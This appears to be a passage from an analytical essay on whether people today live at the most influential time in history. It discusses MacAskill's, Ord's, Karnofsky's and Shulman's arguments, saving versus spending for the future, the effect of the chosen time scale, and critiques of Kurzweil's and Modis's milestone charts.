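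| Way of setting the prior | This century | Next ten centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances over a billion years | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| MacAskill's original 2019 prior | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Kiely's method, with a 1% risk of extinction per century | 4.7% | 27% |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Jeffreys prior, counting centuries | 0.025% | 0.25% |
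| Laplace's rule, counting people | 5% | 33% |
| Jeffreys prior, counting people | 2.4% | 18% |

The present century gets about a tenth of the millennium's probability in most rows, and at most about a sixth in any row. MacAskill considers a more modest claim, that people today are among the most influential of those who will live in the next thousand years. He finds this much more plausible than the original claim but still doubts it, because the arguments from fast growth and life on one planet could apply equally well to the next few centuries.

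Slow growth does not directly affect a prior that gives every century an equal chance. The simmer scenario's 25,000 years are 250 centuries out of ten million, whether the economy grows at 2% or 0.2%. Slow growth would matter if it kept people on Earth forever. There would then be 10<sup>16</sup> future people instead of 10<sup>24</sup>, and the prior probability of being among the million most influential would rise from one in a million trillion to one in ten billion. People who doubt that humanity will ever settle space should therefore start with a prior 100 million times higher, though they would still need a Bayes factor of about a billion to raise the probability to one in ten.

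Ord's figures don't depend on growth either when he counts centuries, but they do depend on population size when he counts people. If slow growth came with a population a tenth as large over the whole millennium, the chance of a decisive event in that time would fall from 33% to about 5%.

Growth matters more if, as Shulman suggests, the chance of lock-in depends on technology. Suppose a decisive event has a 5% chance of happening in a century of 2% growth, and that chance falls in proportion to growth. In the simmer scenario, with 0.2% growth, each later century would have a chance of about 0.5%. The event would then be slightly more likely to happen in the present century (5%) than in the next nine combined (4.2%). But if it didn't happen this century, there would be about a 70% chance of it happening in the following 249 centuries.

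## Whether later people will have more influence, and what that means for acting now

MacAskill has another reason for doubting that people today are the most influential, and it doesn't depend on anyone's prior. He thinks people have been getting better at using resources to do good, mainly because they know more, and he expects this to continue. If he is right, people who care about the distant future have a strong reason to save their money for later generations to spend.

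### What people knew in 1600, 1920 and 1970

MacAskill imagines a well-educated European in 1600 who could either spend money on improving the long-run future or pass it on to people today. He thinks it's clear that we should want them to pass it on. This person didn't know that a supervolcano could threaten humanity, and could have done nothing about one. They believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. Most importantly, they accepted slavery and torture, and thought that women and people of other races and religions mattered less than Christian European men.

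MacAskill admits that the comparison with 1920 or 1970 is less clear, because some dangers from new technology were already foreseeable. But scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and reached a consensus on human-caused climate change between the 1970s and the 1990s. Population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. MacAskill doubts that anyone would have reliably put preventing extinction ahead of other good causes without this field.

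Knowledge adds to influence. Suppose a unit of resources does one unit of good if spent well and none if spent badly. A person with a 60% chance of choosing well can expect to do 0.6 units of good, and a person with an 80% chance can expect to do 0.8. The less knowledgeable person should hand the resources over, even if the transfer reduces the expected good by up to 0.2 units.

People today don't know how large a disaster it would take to kill everyone, or how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous benefit. MacAskill expects later generations to make progress on such questions and therefore make better choices than we can. Parfit had similar hopes for ethics, which he thought people had only recently begun to study without religion. MacAskill points out that these hopes fit badly with Parfit's belief that he lived at the hinge of history.

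The argument doesn't imply that people should save forever. Knowledge will eventually grow more slowly, and MacAskill thinks this may already have been happening for 50 years. At some point, people will lose more by waiting than they gain from learning.

In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Shulman disputed the recent part of the trend. He thought it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than the present for one extra altruist to work on reducing long-run risks. Alan Turing and other computing pioneers had discussed the dangers of AI, and people had worried about engineered plagues since the early 20th century. Few people were working on these problems, so one more person could have made a large difference, since founding a field does much more good than making an existing one 1% larger.

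MacAskill wrote that an altruist a few decades earlier would not have thought of the risks from AI or synthetic biology. He later called this claim "at least too strong, and probably just wrong", though he wasn't sure he would have picked out AI in the 1950s. A group of futurists in the late 1980s concentrated on nanotechnology, which turned out to matter less. If Shulman is right about 1960, influence rose for centuries and then began to fall, so the comparison with 1600 is weak evidence about whether it will rise or fall next.

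The argument also depends on moral progress. MacAskill concedes that if values are a matter of preference, the Victorians might reasonably have promoted their own values clumsily instead of leaving their money to people with different ones. Ben Snodin, in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, has some sympathy for the idea that there are only moral fashions, in which case recent societies would seem better than older ones because they think more like us. Later people would still know more about how to achieve their aims, but present donors might not share those aims.

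### Mogensen's objections

If influence has always been rising, people today have more of it than anyone before them. Mogensen points out that this is also a claim to be special, and that MacAskill's own method of setting priors gives it a low probability. MacAskill could answer that if influence rises steadily, every generation has more than the ones before it, so there is no coincidence to explain. But Mogensen notes that MacAskill says little about whether influence rose from one past period to the next. MacAskill mostly compares past dates with the present, which doesn't establish a steady trend.

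The hunter-gatherer example raised the question of whose beliefs we should use to judge the expected good of an act, and the same question affects the comparison with 1600. Judged by our beliefs, a European in 1600 may have had some extremely valuable options without knowing it. Similarly, bad values make people less likely to choose the best option but don't make that option any less good. So on MacAskill's original definition, neither ignorance nor bad values should lower our estimate of how influential people were in 1600.

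The revised definition of influence avoids both problems, because someone in 1600 who tried to do the most good as they saw it would probably have chosen badly.

Mogensen finds it hard to separate direct spending from investment. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more impartial altruists as investment. But he also says that people in 1600, who otherwise lacked direct influence, may have had some by shaping lasting values, for instance through religious institutions. It isn't clear why changing people's values should count as investment in the first case and direct spending in the second. Counting everything done for the sake of the distant future as investment would treat the two cases alike, but it would also make work to prevent extinction an investment, and longtermists would have no choice to make between spending and investing.

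What counts as direct spending affects how influential the past looks. Shulman suggested that a longtermist in 1600 should have helped institutions such as science grow. If that counts as direct spending, people in 1600 may have had great influence. MacAskill replied that nobody at the time could have known that supporting science was a good way to shape the distant future.

Mogensen adds that even a real rise in the value of spending need not favour saving. Suppose a unit of resources did one unit of good in 1600 whether people spent or invested it, and does ten units today either way. Spending has become ten times as effective, but investing is no more attractive relative to spending than it was before. People deciding what to do now need to compare spending with investing, and MacAskill compares only the good that spending does at different dates.

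But this example requires savers to lose most of their money. A unit saved in 1600 could do ten units of good today if all of it reached the present, so for saving to do only one unit of good, no more than a tenth could have reached the present on average. Mogensen's objection therefore means MacAskill needs evidence about how much of people's savings reaches the generations they want to help.

### The advantage of coming earlier

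Mogensen finds it surprising that influence could rise over time, because people can affect only the future, and those who live earlier have more of it ahead of them. MacAskill accepts this but thinks it changes little. If civilization lasts a billion years, people living 200 years from now will have only one five-millionth less of it ahead of them.

Shulman described a much larger advantage for people in early periods. A decisive event may happen before later people can act, and later people will probably have to share their influence with a far larger population. He thought both points strongly favoured early periods, as long as something could be settled then and some people were trying to influence it.

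MacAskill called this comment really important and said he should have included its points in his post. But he didn't think a small population could make up for complete ignorance of how to improve the long-run future. If people could steer the distant future no better than chance until they had computers the size of solar systems, the most influential people would live after those computers were built, however large the population was by then. The two advantages matter only if people today have some idea of how to improve the long-run future.

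### One planet and a small population

MacAskill grants that the present is unusual because everyone lives on one planet, where a single disaster could kill everyone and nearly anyone can communicate with anyone else almost instantly. A message to a settlement near even the closest other star would take four years.

Civilization is also small compared with what it could become. If people settled 0.1% of the galaxy's stars, with the same population and wealth around each star as Earth has now, the economy would be 100 million times larger, and a fixed sum of money would be a correspondingly smaller share of it. This is why MacAskill gives so much weight to civilization's small size.

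He gives less weight to the danger of living on one planet. He puts the risk of an asteroid collision at about one in 100 million a year, and astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across. Many mammal species survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and humans are far more numerous and widespread than any other large animal. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and he attributes almost two-thirds of that risk to misaligned AI. A second planet would offer little protection against an AI system that could kill everyone on the first, which weakens Parfit's argument that settling space would end the critical period.

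None of these features is unique to this century. MacAskill thinks that after a long period on Earth, people may stay mostly within the solar system for considerably longer. Light takes only about an hour to cross the diameter of the asteroid belt, so one person or group could still influence everyone else fairly easily. Fast growth could also last for several more centuries. These arguments are therefore reasons to expect more influence in the next few thousand years than in the distant future, but not to expect more in this century than in the ones soon after it.

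Slow growth makes it harder to single out this century, because it would probably delay the settlement of space. For illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance that the most influential century comes while everyone still lives on Earth, and that each century until then is equally likely:

- If people leave after 500 years, each century gets 10% ÷ 5, or 2%.
- If they leave after 25,000 years, each century gets 10% ÷ 250, or 0.04%.

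The total might rise above 10% if people stayed longer, but even at 100%, each of the 250 centuries would get only 0.4%. An early slowdown therefore affects MacAskill's two arguments in opposite ways. It means fewer centuries of fast growth, which makes the present rarer, but more centuries on one planet, which makes the present more ordinary. Someone who expects a slowdown can still consider this century special if they think influence comes mainly from rapid invention, but if they think it comes mainly from civilization being small and close together, they will expect many similar centuries ahead.

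### What 200 years of saving would do

Whether this century or a later one is more influential matters because money grows while people wait. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, savings would be about 17,000 times as large after 200 years:

1.05<sup>200</sup> ≈ 17,300

Much of this gain would only keep up with a growing economy, so MacAskill also considers the savings' share of the world economy. If the return is one percentage point higher than economic growth, that share becomes about seven times as large in 200 years.

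This doesn't require fast growth. In a simmer scenario where the economy grew by 0.2% a year and savings earned 1.2%, savings would grow only about 11-fold in 200 years, but their share of the economy would rise about sevenfold. Nobody knows whether returns would stay above growth in such an economy.

To decide when to spend, MacAskill uses a model by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the good that a donor does at a given time depends on three things. They are the amount spent (*x*), how quickly extra spending becomes less useful (η), and how good the opportunities are at that time (*h*). MacAskill's influentialness is *h*. With the standard formula for diminishing returns, and η between 0 and 1,

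good done = *h* × *x*<sup>1−η</sup> ÷ (1 − η)

If η is 0, twice the spending does twice as much good. If η is 0.5, it takes four times the spending to do twice as much good. Suppose a donor with a share *x* of the economy must choose between spending everything now and spending everything in 200 years. For spending now to be better, the present has to be about seven times as influential if η is 0, but only about 2.6 times (roughly the square root of seven) if η is 0.5.

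Because of diminishing returns, donors have a reason to spend some of their money now and save some for later. In Shulman's example, a period ten times as influential as others should get ten times as much spending, not all of it. MacAskill replied that he also favoured a mixed strategy, with a significant share going to work on near-term risks.

The model also has a discount rate, which covers the chance that extinction or lock-in will happen before anyone spends the money, so MacAskill leaves this risk out of his measure of influence. Snodin finds this strange, because the paper otherwise hardly uses the model. His objection is reasonable, since the risk affects the decision whether it is counted in the discount rate or in the measure of influence.

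Savings can also fail to reach the people meant to spend them. One commenter on MacAskill's post knew of no reliable way to pass resources on to future centuries. If a fund had a 1% chance each year of losing its money or abandoning its purpose, it would have a 13% chance of lasting 200 years. That risk would almost exactly cancel the sevenfold increase in the fund's share of the economy.

A saver's share of the world's wealth also could not keep growing for a whole simmer scenario. A fund that began with a millionth of that wealth and grew one percentage point a year faster than the economy would own everything after about 1,400 years. Another commenter expected a foundation that held half the world's wealth to face new taxes long before that. Saving may therefore be a good plan for a few centuries, but people cannot count on it for 25,000 years.

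Shlegeris argued that anyone who shares MacAskill's suspicion of arguments that make people today exceptional should also distrust the argument for saving. If money could grow exponentially for so long, the earliest savers would have far better opportunities than almost everyone else who ever lived.

### The next thousand years

Donors cannot send money to the past and probably can't send it millions of years ahead, so MacAskill also considers the more modest claim about the next thousand years. That claim compares people today with at most hundreds of billions of others, rather than trillions upon trillions, but he still doubts it. He leaves open a small chance that money could be saved for longer than a thousand years, which could have great expected value if the fund grew large enough.

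Snodin thinks the low prior stops mattering much over this shorter period. Suppose donors should spend their money in one particular 20-year period during the next thousand years. The prior probability that they are living in that period is

20 ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 50

Raising this probability to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of only about 5, compared with the 11 million that MacAskill's larger claim could require. Two independent trials with barely significant results would provide more than enough evidence. Snodin adds that donors would probably want to spend something now based on the prior alone. But this claim about when to spend is easier to support than the claim that people alive now are the most influential of the millennium.

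Some of MacAskill's readers doubted that it mattered at all whether a time was the *most* influential. One argued that a donor should compare how much good an extra unit of resources would do now with how much good it would do later, allowing for how much of it would reach that later time. A century could be only the twentieth most influential and still be the best time to spend, if money couldn't reach any of the 19 more influential ones.

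Shlegeris similarly supported working on specific dangers now, because he considered it plausible enough that this is the decisive century. He agreed that influence may still be rising, and thought the year someone builds the first superintelligence would matter more than the year he was writing. Part of the work he supported could be preparation, such as training people to be ready when more advanced AI was close. He distinguished this from saving for billions of years without a particular plan.

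MacAskill answers that even if the present is very influential, donors should try to save their resources for any later time that offers better opportunities. This holds only if enough of the money lasts until then. He had also allowed in 2019 that longtermists should perhaps put significant resources into near-term work even if there were only a 0.1% chance that this was the most influential time. On that view, even if the present is very unlikely to be the most influential time, that doesn't settle what people should do.

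### MacAskill's change of view

By 2025, MacAskill had moved to the research group Forethought and was working on how to prepare for human-level AI. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked him about his earlier scepticism. MacAskill said he had relied mainly on the "outside view", which means expecting long-run trends to continue and doubting that the present is special. He now had more trust in the "inside view", which means trying to understand what is driving events.

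He first pointed to the inside view's record. He had informally compared the predictions of both approaches, and thought that some people who used the inside view had "consistently had the right answer". His examples were the early spread of COVID-19, the date of a vaccine, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. Some of these people had also bet their own money and earned far higher returns than the market. This record bears on his earlier argument that people judge such matters too unreliably to overcome a low prior. But he regretted not making the comparison more formally, and a list of remembered successes may leave out failures.

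His next reason was better evidence about AI. He said people were in a "radically different position epistemically compared to 2017", because AI models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research and researchers had documented rapid growth in computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. He took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and of very rapid technological change soon afterwards. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, did not share many of his views.

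Finally, he argued that "the next five or 10 years really are a special time." His earlier arguments, from fast growth and a single planet, had not picked out particular years. He said companies were increasing their investment in AI so quickly that it was going from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one. This could happen only once, so he expected unusually fast progress while it lasted.

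MacAskill didn't withdraw his argument that later people will know more, but rapid AI progress would leave less time for that knowledge to build up. He warned that if AI produced a century of technological progress in a decade, human decisions and institutions wouldn't speed up to match. People couldn't then wait 200 years for wiser successors to make the important choices. He thought they might be able to leave many of those choices, though not all, to a superintelligent AI that shared their aims, which would be much faster than waiting for later generations. He didn't give a new probability that people today are the most influential ever.

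Most of the revision therefore depends on fast AI progress. If AI slowed down for a long time, the inside view's general record would still count in its favor, though its successes in predicting AI would count for less. The evidence that human-level AI was close would have been misleading. The burst of investment would still have happened only once, but it would have ended without a decisive outcome, and people would again face a long period on one planet in which knowledge kept growing. MacAskill's earlier case for expecting the most influential people to come later would then be about as strong as it was in 2020.

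## How the choice of time scale changes the answer

MacAskill now singles out the next five or ten years, Karnofsky this century, and Parfit the next few centuries. All three claims could be true, because a decisive event in 2030 would fall within each period.

### Periods inside periods

Karnofsky makes the same point on Cold Takes with a list of imaginary speakers who each claim to live in the most important period of a given length, and says they could all be right. If the first bacteria could have talked, one of them might have claimed this of the 5-billion-year period in which bacteria would evolve into complex animals. The first complex animals might have claimed it of the eon in which humans would emerge, and someone living through the Scientific Revolution might have claimed it of the millennium in which science and technology would take off. If AI leads to a civilization of digital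 people around 2080, one of them might claim to live in the most important decade, and their more advanced successors might claim to live in the most important day.

If one event matters far more than everything else, the day, decade, century and millennium in which it happens are each the most important of their length. For example, if it happens on a particular day in 2080, that is the most important day in history, the 2080s are the most important decade, and the same is true of the century and millennium that contain them. The reasoning works only from shorter periods to longer ones. Someone who knows that this is the most important millennium still doesn't know which of its ten centuries matters most.

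If importance is spread over many events, the most important century may not fall within the most important millennium. Suppose one millennium contains a single event worth 10 units and nothing else important happens in it, while every century of another millennium is worth 3 units. The century with the 10-unit event is the most important, but the other millennium is more important overall, with a total of 30 units.

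Longer periods make the claim easier to satisfy, and so less informative. The bacterium's claim is an extreme case. Life began about 4 billion years ago and the Earth may stay habitable for about another billion, so those 5 billion years cover the whole span of life on Earth. Any decisive event on Earth during that time would make the claim true.

Now suppose people knew that the decisive event would come in the next 5,000 years but had no idea when. They could be certain that they were living in the most important 5,000-year period. The chance that the event would come in the next thousand years would be 20%, and for the next three centuries, one reading of Parfit's "next few", it would be 6%. The chance that the next hundred years would be the "most important century" would be only 2%. Karnofsky's wake-up call would apply equally to all 50 centuries and give people in this one no special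 reason to hurry. To justify a probability above 2%, he needs evidence about when the event will come, which his arguments about AI are meant to supply.

The answer can also depend on where calendar centuries happen to begin and end. A decisive event in January 2101 would make the twenty-second century the most important, though many people alive today would live to see it.

### Years, births and doublings

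Karnofsky notes that a decade might feel to a digital person the way a century or more feels to us. If digital people thought a thousand times faster than we do, each would live through nearly three years in a calendar day. The periods on his list get shorter in calendar time, but the last few may not be shorter for the people living through them, so years may not be the right unit for measuring them.

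The twentieth century's share of history depends on whether we count years or births. It makes up less than 1% of the 12,000 years up to 2000, a period that covers the whole history of farming, but about 9% of the births in that period. The Population Reference Bureau, a research organization in Washington, estimates that there were about 9.5 billion births in the twentieth century and 105 billion between 8000 BC and 2000. The two thousand years before 8000 BC add less than a billion.

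A count of births gives a baby who died in its first week the same weight as someone who lived to 80. Counting years lived corrects for this and raises the twentieth century's share, because people lived much longer then. The figure in the table assumes steady population growth between the Bureau's estimates, which include 5 million people in 8000 BC, 300 million in AD 1 and 6.1 billion in 2000.

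On Maddison's figures, world output grew nearly 19-fold in the twentieth century, which is 4.2 doublings. It had also grown about 19-fold between AD 1 and 1900, so one century had as many doublings as the previous nineteen. Nobody has good output figures for earlier times. But if income per person hardly changed before AD 1, output grew about as much as population, or 60-fold, which adds 5.9 doublings.

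A fourth way is to count major events. The physicist Theodore Modis lists 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026). Nine fall within these 12,000 years, and three of those nine belong to the twentieth century: modern physics; nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, counted as one milestone; and the internet.

| Unit | Twentieth century | 12,000 years to 2000 | Twentieth century's share |
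|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 100 | 12,000 | 0.8% |
| Births | 9.5 billion | 106 billion | 9% |
| Years lived by everyone | 305 billion | 1.8 trillion | 17% |
| Doublings of world output | 4.2 | 14.4 | 29% |
| Milestones listed by Modis | 3 | 9 | 33% |

The early population figures are rough. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) estimates the world population at about 150 million at the time of Christ, half the Bureau's estimate, and 700 million in the mid-seventeenth century. His numbers would raise the twentieth century's share of years lived from 17% to about 20%, but no plausible correction would close the gap between 0.8% and 29%.

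Which unit to use depends on what could bring the decisive event. The chance of an asteroid strike doesn't depend on how many people are alive, so calendar years are the right unit for asteroids. If the event is an idea or a political movement that anyone might start, it makes sense to count people, as Ord does. If new technology will bring it, doublings of output may be the best unit available. But counting in doublings assumes that decisive events come with growth, which is one of the points in dispute. The table therefore can't show that the twentieth century was important, only what share of the chances for a decisive event it had under each view of what brings such events.

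If annual growth falls from 2% to 0.2% after this century, this century will contain 2.9 of the roughly 17 doublings in the next 5,000 years. Counting doublings instead of years therefore raises its chance of containing the decisive event from 2% to 17%.

### Charts and their axes

Charts also depend on the choice of time scale, which readers may not notice. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky charts the size of the world economy twice using the same data. The chart that starts in 1950 is close to a straight line, which a reader would naturally extend. The one that starts in 5000 BC is almost flat for most of its length and then turns nearly vertical.

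Both charts have a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each tenfold increase takes up the same height. Growth at any constant percentage rate makes a straight line on such a chart. If the data are right, the bend in the longer chart therefore reflects a real change in the growth rate.

Steady growth always looks as if it has just taken off when it is plotted on a linear vertical axis. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil writes of the "knee" of an exponential curve, the stage where it starts to become explosive. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) drew four sections of a single exponential curve with different vertical scales. The knee seemed to come at time 70 on one and at time 7 on another. An exponential curve grows by the same percentage everywhere, so it has no knee, and the apparent one depends on where the chart ends.

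Karnofsky's timeline of the galaxy has no vertical axis, and its time axis is linear. He defends the linear axis in a footnote, arguing that his claim is about a small number of years out of a very large number, and that a linear axis shows this best. He accepts that logarithmic axes often make strange charts look more reasonable, but he thinks this chart looks strange because the situation is strange.

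He also describes the axis that would make his timeline look least strange, the logarithm of the distance from the year 2100. Using it, he admits, "would basically bake in my argument" that this is a very special time. The span from 13.8 billion years before 2100 to one year before it covers about ten powers of ten, and the last hundred years take up two of them. The twenty-first century would therefore fill a fifth of the chart, compared with one part in 138 million on a linear axis. A logarithmic chart measured back from 1500 would give the fifteenth century the same share.

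### Kurzweil's straight line

Kurzweil's best-known chart has almost the same kind of axis, except that it measures back from the present. He published it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted a "singularity" around 2045, when technological change would become too fast for people to follow. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone in the history of life and technology happened, and the vertical axis shows how long the next one took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic. Kurzweil plotted 15 lists of milestones, and they fall close to one straight line, with the intervals shrinking from billions of years to decades. The chart appears to show a single acceleration from the first life to the computer.

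Modis, who had collected the data, objected to how Kurzweil used them. He says in *The Singularity Myth* that he tried to find independent lists but did not succeed very well. Only Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar covered the whole period with dates. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer supplied a list without dates, so Modis added the dates himself. Another list came from a biology professor's class assignment, and one consisted of Modis's own guesses. Kurzweil then added the average of 13 of the lists as another list, and so, Modis complains, "boasts evidence from 15 independent sources!"

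The recent end of the line is particularly weak. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis explains that he included his own list partly because all the others except Sagan's neglected the twentieth century, and he thought even Sagan had sometimes chosen events to fill the slots in his calendar. Modis then sorted all 302 dates into buckets that grew logarithmically wider into the past, chosen so that each held one cluster of events, and took one date from each cluster. Buckets like these tend to produce dates evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which is the pattern in Kurzweil's chart.

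The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2001), in *Postscript Re*, had already asked whether people who see such trends are playing "connect-the-dots" with an arbitrary selection of milestones. But arbitrary selection alone would not explain why so many lists agree. To explain the agreement, critics need a bias that all the list-makers share, and fading memory is the obvious candidate.

Suppose that people remember fewer events the further back they look, in proportion to the distance. At a distance of *t* years before the present, they remember *k*/*t* events per year, where *k* is a constant. The number of remembered events between two distances is then

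∫ (*k*/*t*) d*t* = *k* ln(*t*<sub>2</sub> ÷ *t*<sub>1</sub>)

This depends only on the ratio of the distances. As many events fall between 100 and 200 years ago as between 1 and 2 billion years ago. On average, each event is therefore a fixed number of times as far away as the next one. If that number is *r*, the gap after an event at distance *t* is

gap = *t* − *t*/*r* = *t* × (1 − 1/*r*)

The gap is a fixed fraction of the distance *t*, so log(gap) = log *t* + a constant, which is a straight line with a slope of one. This result doesn't depend on the date. People in any year would get the same line, with the gaps shrinking to nothing in their own time, even if important events had always happened at a constant rate.

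Modis's dates fit this pattern well. Apart from the most recent, his 28 combined milestones run from 15.5 billion years ago to 50 years ago, and each is on average 2.1 times as long ago as the next. So the gap after a milestone is typically a little over half the time from that milestone to the present.

Modis raised this problem himself in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter. He recalls someone telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wonders whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people in a thousand years will know what Facebook or the internet was. He writes that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the exponential pattern of his milestones, and that the pattern would then have nothing to do with 2045 or any other year.

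Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, found a similar pattern over a shorter period. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he observes that over 40,000 years, or about 512 lifetimes, the intervals between the most notable events seem to shrink toward zero within the next few decades. He then asks whether this is a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past. In his paper *2006* (2007), he suggests that people may give equal amounts of memory to exponentially longer stretches of time, so that events always seem to be accelerating.

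After the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line on Kurzweil's chart to the present, Kurzweil replied by email that a plot with two logarithmic axes cannot validly be extended. He said a trend can be extended only if the time axis is linear, and only after checking that the trend will not level off. Washington Monthly printed the email in *the singularity* (2005), and Kurzweil repeated the point in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He is right, since the extended line would have a new milestone arriving every few days within a fortnight of the present. But his reply also means that the chart cannot support a forecast. Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends mainly on the growth of computing power, which he plots against linear time.

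Others have taken the line as evidence of a real date. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* points out that the curve is hyperbolic, rather than exponential as Kurzweil calls it, so it reaches infinity at a particular time, which the paper estimates as 2029. If memory alone explained the curve, it should reach infinity around 2000, when the list-makers were writing. Moving the date by 29 years changes its distance from an event 1,000 years ago by only 3%, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the last few points, where the data are weakest.

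Modis prefers a curve on which change speeds up, peaks around now and then slows. In his later update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he writes that if change were exponential, new milestones should have appeared in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but none did. He now counts AI as a milestone, dated 2023, and says the gaps between milestones have recently been shortening more slowly. The last four gaps on his list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. However, Schmidhuber remarks that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance. If list-makers leave out recent events for that reason, change will seem to slow just before the present, even if it hasn't.

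Adding AI also moved the endpoint to 2023, and the old pattern returned. Modis's previous five milestones lie 28, 74, 120, 223 and 510 years before that date, so each is again about twice as far back as the one that followed it. Fading memory would produce this spacing, but real acceleration would look much the same.

### Redrawing the chart from 1500 or 1900

Drawing the chart from an earlier date would help distinguish the two explanations. If memory produces the line, a list made in 1900 should show the gaps between milestones shrinking to nothing in 1900. If change has really been accelerating toward 2029, each gap should be a little over half the time remaining until 2029, whenever people made the list.

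| List made in | Milestone in | Years to the next one, if memory explains the line | Years to the next one, if change accelerates toward 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1800 | 53 | 121 |
| 1900 | 1890 | 5 | 74 |
| 1500 | 1400 | 53 | 333 |
| 1500 | 1490 | 5 | 286 |

The predictions differ so much that even crude lists could distinguish between them, but the lists must have been written at the time. Cutting off a modern list at 1900 doesn't work, because its author has already chosen which older events to leave out. Modis's 28 milestones, for example, include none between about 1777 and 1900, so a chart drawn from them would suggest that the nineteenth century was uneventful.

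In *The Wonderful Century* (1898), the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace counted 24 great inventions and discoveries from the nineteenth century, including railways, matches, photography and antiseptic surgery, and 15 from all earlier ages together. Wallace was writing to celebrate the period, which may have inflated his count. Most of his 24 have since dropped out of short lists like Modis's or been merged into broader entries such as the Industrial Revolution. This is good evidence that people remember fewer separate milestones from a period as it recedes. It doesn't show that the acceleration was imaginary, because the world economy did grow faster in the nineteenth century than in any before it.

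A popular book from 1499 suggests that people do not always favor recent events. In it, the Italian scholar Polydore Vergil wrote about the inventors of things and gave most of the credit to the ancients, although he included printing. He did not make a dated list of milestones, so his book can't be plotted against Kurzweil's list. But educated Europeans of his time admired antiquity more than their own age, and their memory of the past did not fade in proportion to how long ago it was. The bias toward recent events is probably a habit of societies that expect progress, not a universal law.

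Some writers today also put the climax in the past. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, quoted in Fabius Maximus' *a singularity approaches* (2016), argues that the singularity was over by the end of 1918. By then, he says, technology had grown unpredictably, daily life had changed beyond recognition, and people had overcome old limits of space and time. Modis formed a similar impression from his own data in 2002. He thought the rate of change had risen most sharply around the invention of the steam engine and had stayed high but fairly constant through the twentieth century.

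### Whether the growth figures have the same flaw

Karnofsky offers economic growth as a check on the bias toward recent events. It is a good check because estimates of population and output don't depend on which events people find memorable.

The figures also pass the change-of-vantage test. On Maddison's estimates, people looking back from 1820 and from 1998 would both see faster growth than in earlier times. The memory effect requires that they also see the doubling time shrink to nothing in their own day, and neither group would. Von Foerster's population formula, the subject of Slate Star Codex's *1960*, doesn't fit the memory effect either, because it put the date of infinite population 66 years after he published it.

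A weaker version of the flaw remains. Economists have yearly figures for recent decades, but Maddison's earliest growth rate is an average over a thousand years, and averages over longer periods hide more ups and downs. That average would not show an economy growing by half in one century and shrinking back in the next. Distant centuries may therefore look calmer than they were, and some, but not much, of the contrast with the present comes from the spacing of the data. For the average to hide a century like the twentieth, the ancient economy would have had to grow 19-fold and then lose about 95% of its output, and archaeologists would probably have found evidence of such a collapse.

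## Whether people can judge the importance of their own time

Growth figures are only part of the case that the present is unusually important. To infer great influence from fast growth, people also have to judge which events will shape the future, and MacAskill thinks two biases make them bad at this.

One bias is salience, the tendency to give more weight to whatever is easiest to notice. People can see the importance of what is happening around them, but they underrate the future because it will involve technologies and institutions that nobody knows about yet. To a lesser extent, they also underrate the past, because they take its results for granted and find its societies unfamiliar.

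The other is confirmation bias, in which people who already hold a conclusion collect arguments for it instead of weighing both sides. MacAskill counts himself and Parfit among those at risk. Both wanted the world to do much more to prevent human extinction, and their cause would benefit if people who care little about the distant future believed extinction was likely, even if it isn't. They might therefore exaggerate the danger without realizing it.

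Biases can also lead people to underrate their own time. Karnofsky points out that economic growth of a few percent a year has gone on for longer than anyone can remember, so it seems normal and doesn't stand out, although it is only a couple of hundred years old. People who want to seem sensible also have a motive to reject claims that sound grandiose. A list of biases therefore can't show whether people rate their own time too highly or not highly enough.

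### Li Si's one moment

MacAskill's example of salience is Li Si, who urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states in the third century BC. Li Si said that Qin could destroy them as easily as sweeping dust from a kitchen stove, and called this "the one moment in ten thousand ages". He warned that if the king waited, the other states would recover and form an alliance, and nobody would ever be able to conquer them.

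Qin defeated the last of its rivals in 221 BC, so Li Si was right that it could be done. The dynasty collapsed about 15 years later, soon after the court executed Li Si. But the Han dynasty reunited the country within a few years and kept much of Qin's system of government. China later split apart several times, once for more than two and a half centuries, but rulers reunited it each time. They also kept the title of emperor, which the king of Qin adopted after his victory, until 1912.

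This makes Li Si a poor example of someone who misjudged the importance of his time. His claim that the chance would never return is harder to assess because the king took his advice. Had he not, another state might have united China a century later. Li Si was also an ambitious adviser trying to persuade a ruler, so his exaggeration seems to come less from salience than from the motive MacAskill suspects in himself.

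Even so, Li Si may not have been influential in MacAskill's sense. He could foresee the conquest, but he had no way of knowing whether a united China would make the world better or worse over the next 2,000 years.

### Danto's chronicler

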